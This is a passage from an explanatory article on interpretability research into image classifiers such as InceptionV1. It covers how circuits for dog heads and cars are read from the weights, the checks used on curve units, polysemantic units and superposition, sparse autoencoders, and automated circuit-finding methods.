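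A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let $l$ be the evidence for a left-facing head and $r$ the evidence for a right-facing one, and let the final unit compute

$$\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l).$$

A clear left-facing head with $l=5$ and $r=0$ gives 5, and so does its mirror image. A jumble with $l=5$ and $r=5$ gives 0, whereas adding the evidence would give 10. The real circuit behaves only partly like this, and Olah and colleagues note that the later units also receive information about parts of the head by more direct routes.

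Lenc and Vedaldi found that nearly all units in AlexNet's layer 5 tolerate mirroring. Such a unit might ignore where the eyes and snout are, or the network might recognise each direction separately and then merge the two. An invariance curve would look the same in both cases. In InceptionV1, the weights support the second explanation, which may also apply to AlexNet. Olah and colleagues were surprised that InceptionV1 had learned to do this, because ignoring the arrangement would have been easier.

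Merging alone can happen without training, as Cheon and colleagues showed with random networks. The mutual inhibition and the placement of the head beside the neck are harder to attribute to chance, but counting similar patterns in an untrained InceptionV1 would show how often they arise without training.

### What the researchers checked

Olah and colleagues set out seven checks for a claim about a unit, using units that detect curves as their main example.

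| Check | What it involves for a curve unit |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | Images made to excite the unit contain curves |
| Photographs | Strong responses come from curves in the expected direction, moderate ones from less perfect curves |
| Artificial stimuli | Drawn curves excite the unit, but straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly |
| Rotation | As a curve turns, the unit stops firing and the unit for the next direction starts |
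| Incoming weights | The weights describe a way to detect curves |
| Outgoing weights | Units for circles and spirals use the response |
| Handwritten weights | A researcher sets the weights from scratch and gets similar behaviour |

The last check is demanding because the handwritten version should fail if researchers have misunderstood how the unit works. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the seven checks could still miss rare cases in which something else excites the unit.

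Curves are not object parts, and the evidence for the dog-head and car units is less complete. For the dog heads, Olah and colleagues relied on optimised images, photographs and weights, and left the test of editing the circuit's weights for later work. They call their general claims speculative. They also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but described their evidence that the same circuits form in different networks as anecdotal. The car and dog-head circuits therefore show that class labels can produce weights that encode an arrangement, but only for a few units in one network.

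### Chosen examples and small weights

Critics can reasonably object that Olah and colleagues picked circuits that made sense. A network has so many units that a patient search might find a few tidy patterns among thousands of untidy ones. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* partly addresses this objection by letting readers click on any unit and see the 50 units in the previous layer, and the 50 in the next, to which it is most strongly connected. But the tour ends before the layers that contain the car and dog-head units.

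Looking only at strong connections can miss much of what drives a unit. Suppose a car unit has one weight of 2 from a wheel unit and 200 weights of 0.02 from units nobody has examined. If all those units respond equally, the small weights add up to 4 and contribute twice as much as the wheel unit. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the many small weights explain.

Researchers also introduce errors when they multiply the weights of successive layers to get one overall weight, as they often do, because this ignores the rectifier between the layers. Suppose an early unit excites one intermediate unit with weight 1 and inhibits another with weight −1, and both excite a later unit with weight 1. The overall weight is 1 − 1 = 0, as if the early unit had no influence, but with the rectifier it can still drive the later unit through the first path. Voss and colleagues found this problem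 in units that detect boundaries. Olah and colleagues point out that the published dog-head and car weights also skip a rectifier wherever the network first passes its responses through a narrow layer.

A correctly read circuit may still explain little of the network's output. The grids show how windows and wheels affect the car unit, but not how much the label "car" depends on that unit. Texture could determine the label in most cases through other units. The removal experiment on scenes measures the effect on the label, but not how the important units combine earlier ones. An experimenter could measure both by swapping the top and bottom weights from the wheel unit to the car unit, leaving everything else unchanged, and recording how often the network stops labelling photographs of cars as "car".

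### Units that serve several features

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They ruled out the possibility that the unit detects a subtle feature shared by all three, because images optimised to activate it contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Polysemantic units complicate every test of parts. A unit that detects cats' legs but also fires on cars fails a test of selectivity, although the network may use it to detect legs. Switching it off may impair recognition of both cats and cars, so the test does not isolate the role of the legs. The weights are also ambiguous. If two connected units have five meanings each, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

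In the layer after the car unit, InceptionV1 spreads information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping it in a single unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. Later layers can still distinguish dogs from cars as long as photographs rarely contain both. Superposition may explain why probes and clusters outperformed single units on headlights.

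### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to pull such mixtures apart. It rewrites the list of responses at one position, $x$, as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed combination of units called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. There are more features than units, which gives each meaning room to have its own.

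*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. The known curve units did not cover every direction, and Gorton found features that filled several of the gaps. She also looked at photographs sampled from ten levels of response, to avoid judging features by their strongest responses alone.

A unit that responded to curves in two very different directions split into three features, one for each direction and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method. When she trained more autoencoders with stronger penalties, the third feature weakened and the other two grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

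InceptionV1 runs filters of different sizes side by side in separate branches, and Gorton first trained on single branches of some layers. She later found that features were often spread across branches, so the single-branch versions had missed some of the mixing. She calls the work a very early report and does not claim to have shown systematically that the features are easier to interpret. All five layers come before those with the car and dog-head units.

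Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined the five middle layers where those units are found and showed various examples of features concentrated in particular branches. Bozoukov concludes that understanding the network on a larger scale requires more work, and proposes automated interpretation as one way to do it.

Researchers have also applied the method to networks other than InceptionV1. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the final feature stage of an aircraft classifier built on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, emphasise that an experimenter can change a feature's strength and observe the effect on the model. Changing the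 strength of a wheel feature in a convolutional classifier would be a better test of whether the classifier uses that feature than switching off a polysemantic unit, because it would largely preserve the unit's other meanings.

### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing circuits by hand is too slow for a whole network, so recent methods automate the search. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) describes a method that takes photographs of an object category, groups similar image regions in each layer without using labels, and links the groups between layers. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) object in *Granular Concept Circuits* that such groups do not correspond to particular units, which makes it hard to say where in the network a concept arises.

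Their own method starts from the units that respond unusually strongly to a photograph, in the top 1% compared with other images. It links each to units in the next layer that meet two conditions. Switching off the earlier unit must noticeably lower the later unit's response, and the two must share enough of the images that excite them most:

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{earlier}}\cap\mathcal{S}_{\text{later}}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{earlier}}|}.$$

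If 20 of the earlier unit's 50 strongest images are also in the later unit's top 50, the score is 0.4. The method then repeats the search from each newly linked unit. Kwon and colleagues ran it on VGG-19, two ResNets, MobileNetV3 and a transformer. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones they described as sky, flags and a clock.

The conditions are better suited to finding related concepts than to finding part structure. Each link records a strength but not a position, so a car unit that responds more strongly to wheels at the bottom looks the same as one that responds to them anywhere. The method also sets negative effects to zero, which would leave out the inhibition between left- and right-facing dog heads. Requiring overlap between the images that most excite two units could also discard the connection through which a part contributes to a whole.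 A wheel unit may share few of these images with a car unit, since bicycles and trolleys may excite it more than cars do.

Automated methods have therefore extended this work to more networks, but they have not yet shown how common circuits like the car's are. Finding seventeen circuits for one photograph does not show what share of the network's units or behaviour such circuits account for. The autoencoder studies of InceptionV1 give examples but do not report what percentage of the output they explain. The removal experiment on VGG-16 does give such a figure, but only for scenes, and it does not show how the 20 most important units for a scene are built from parts.
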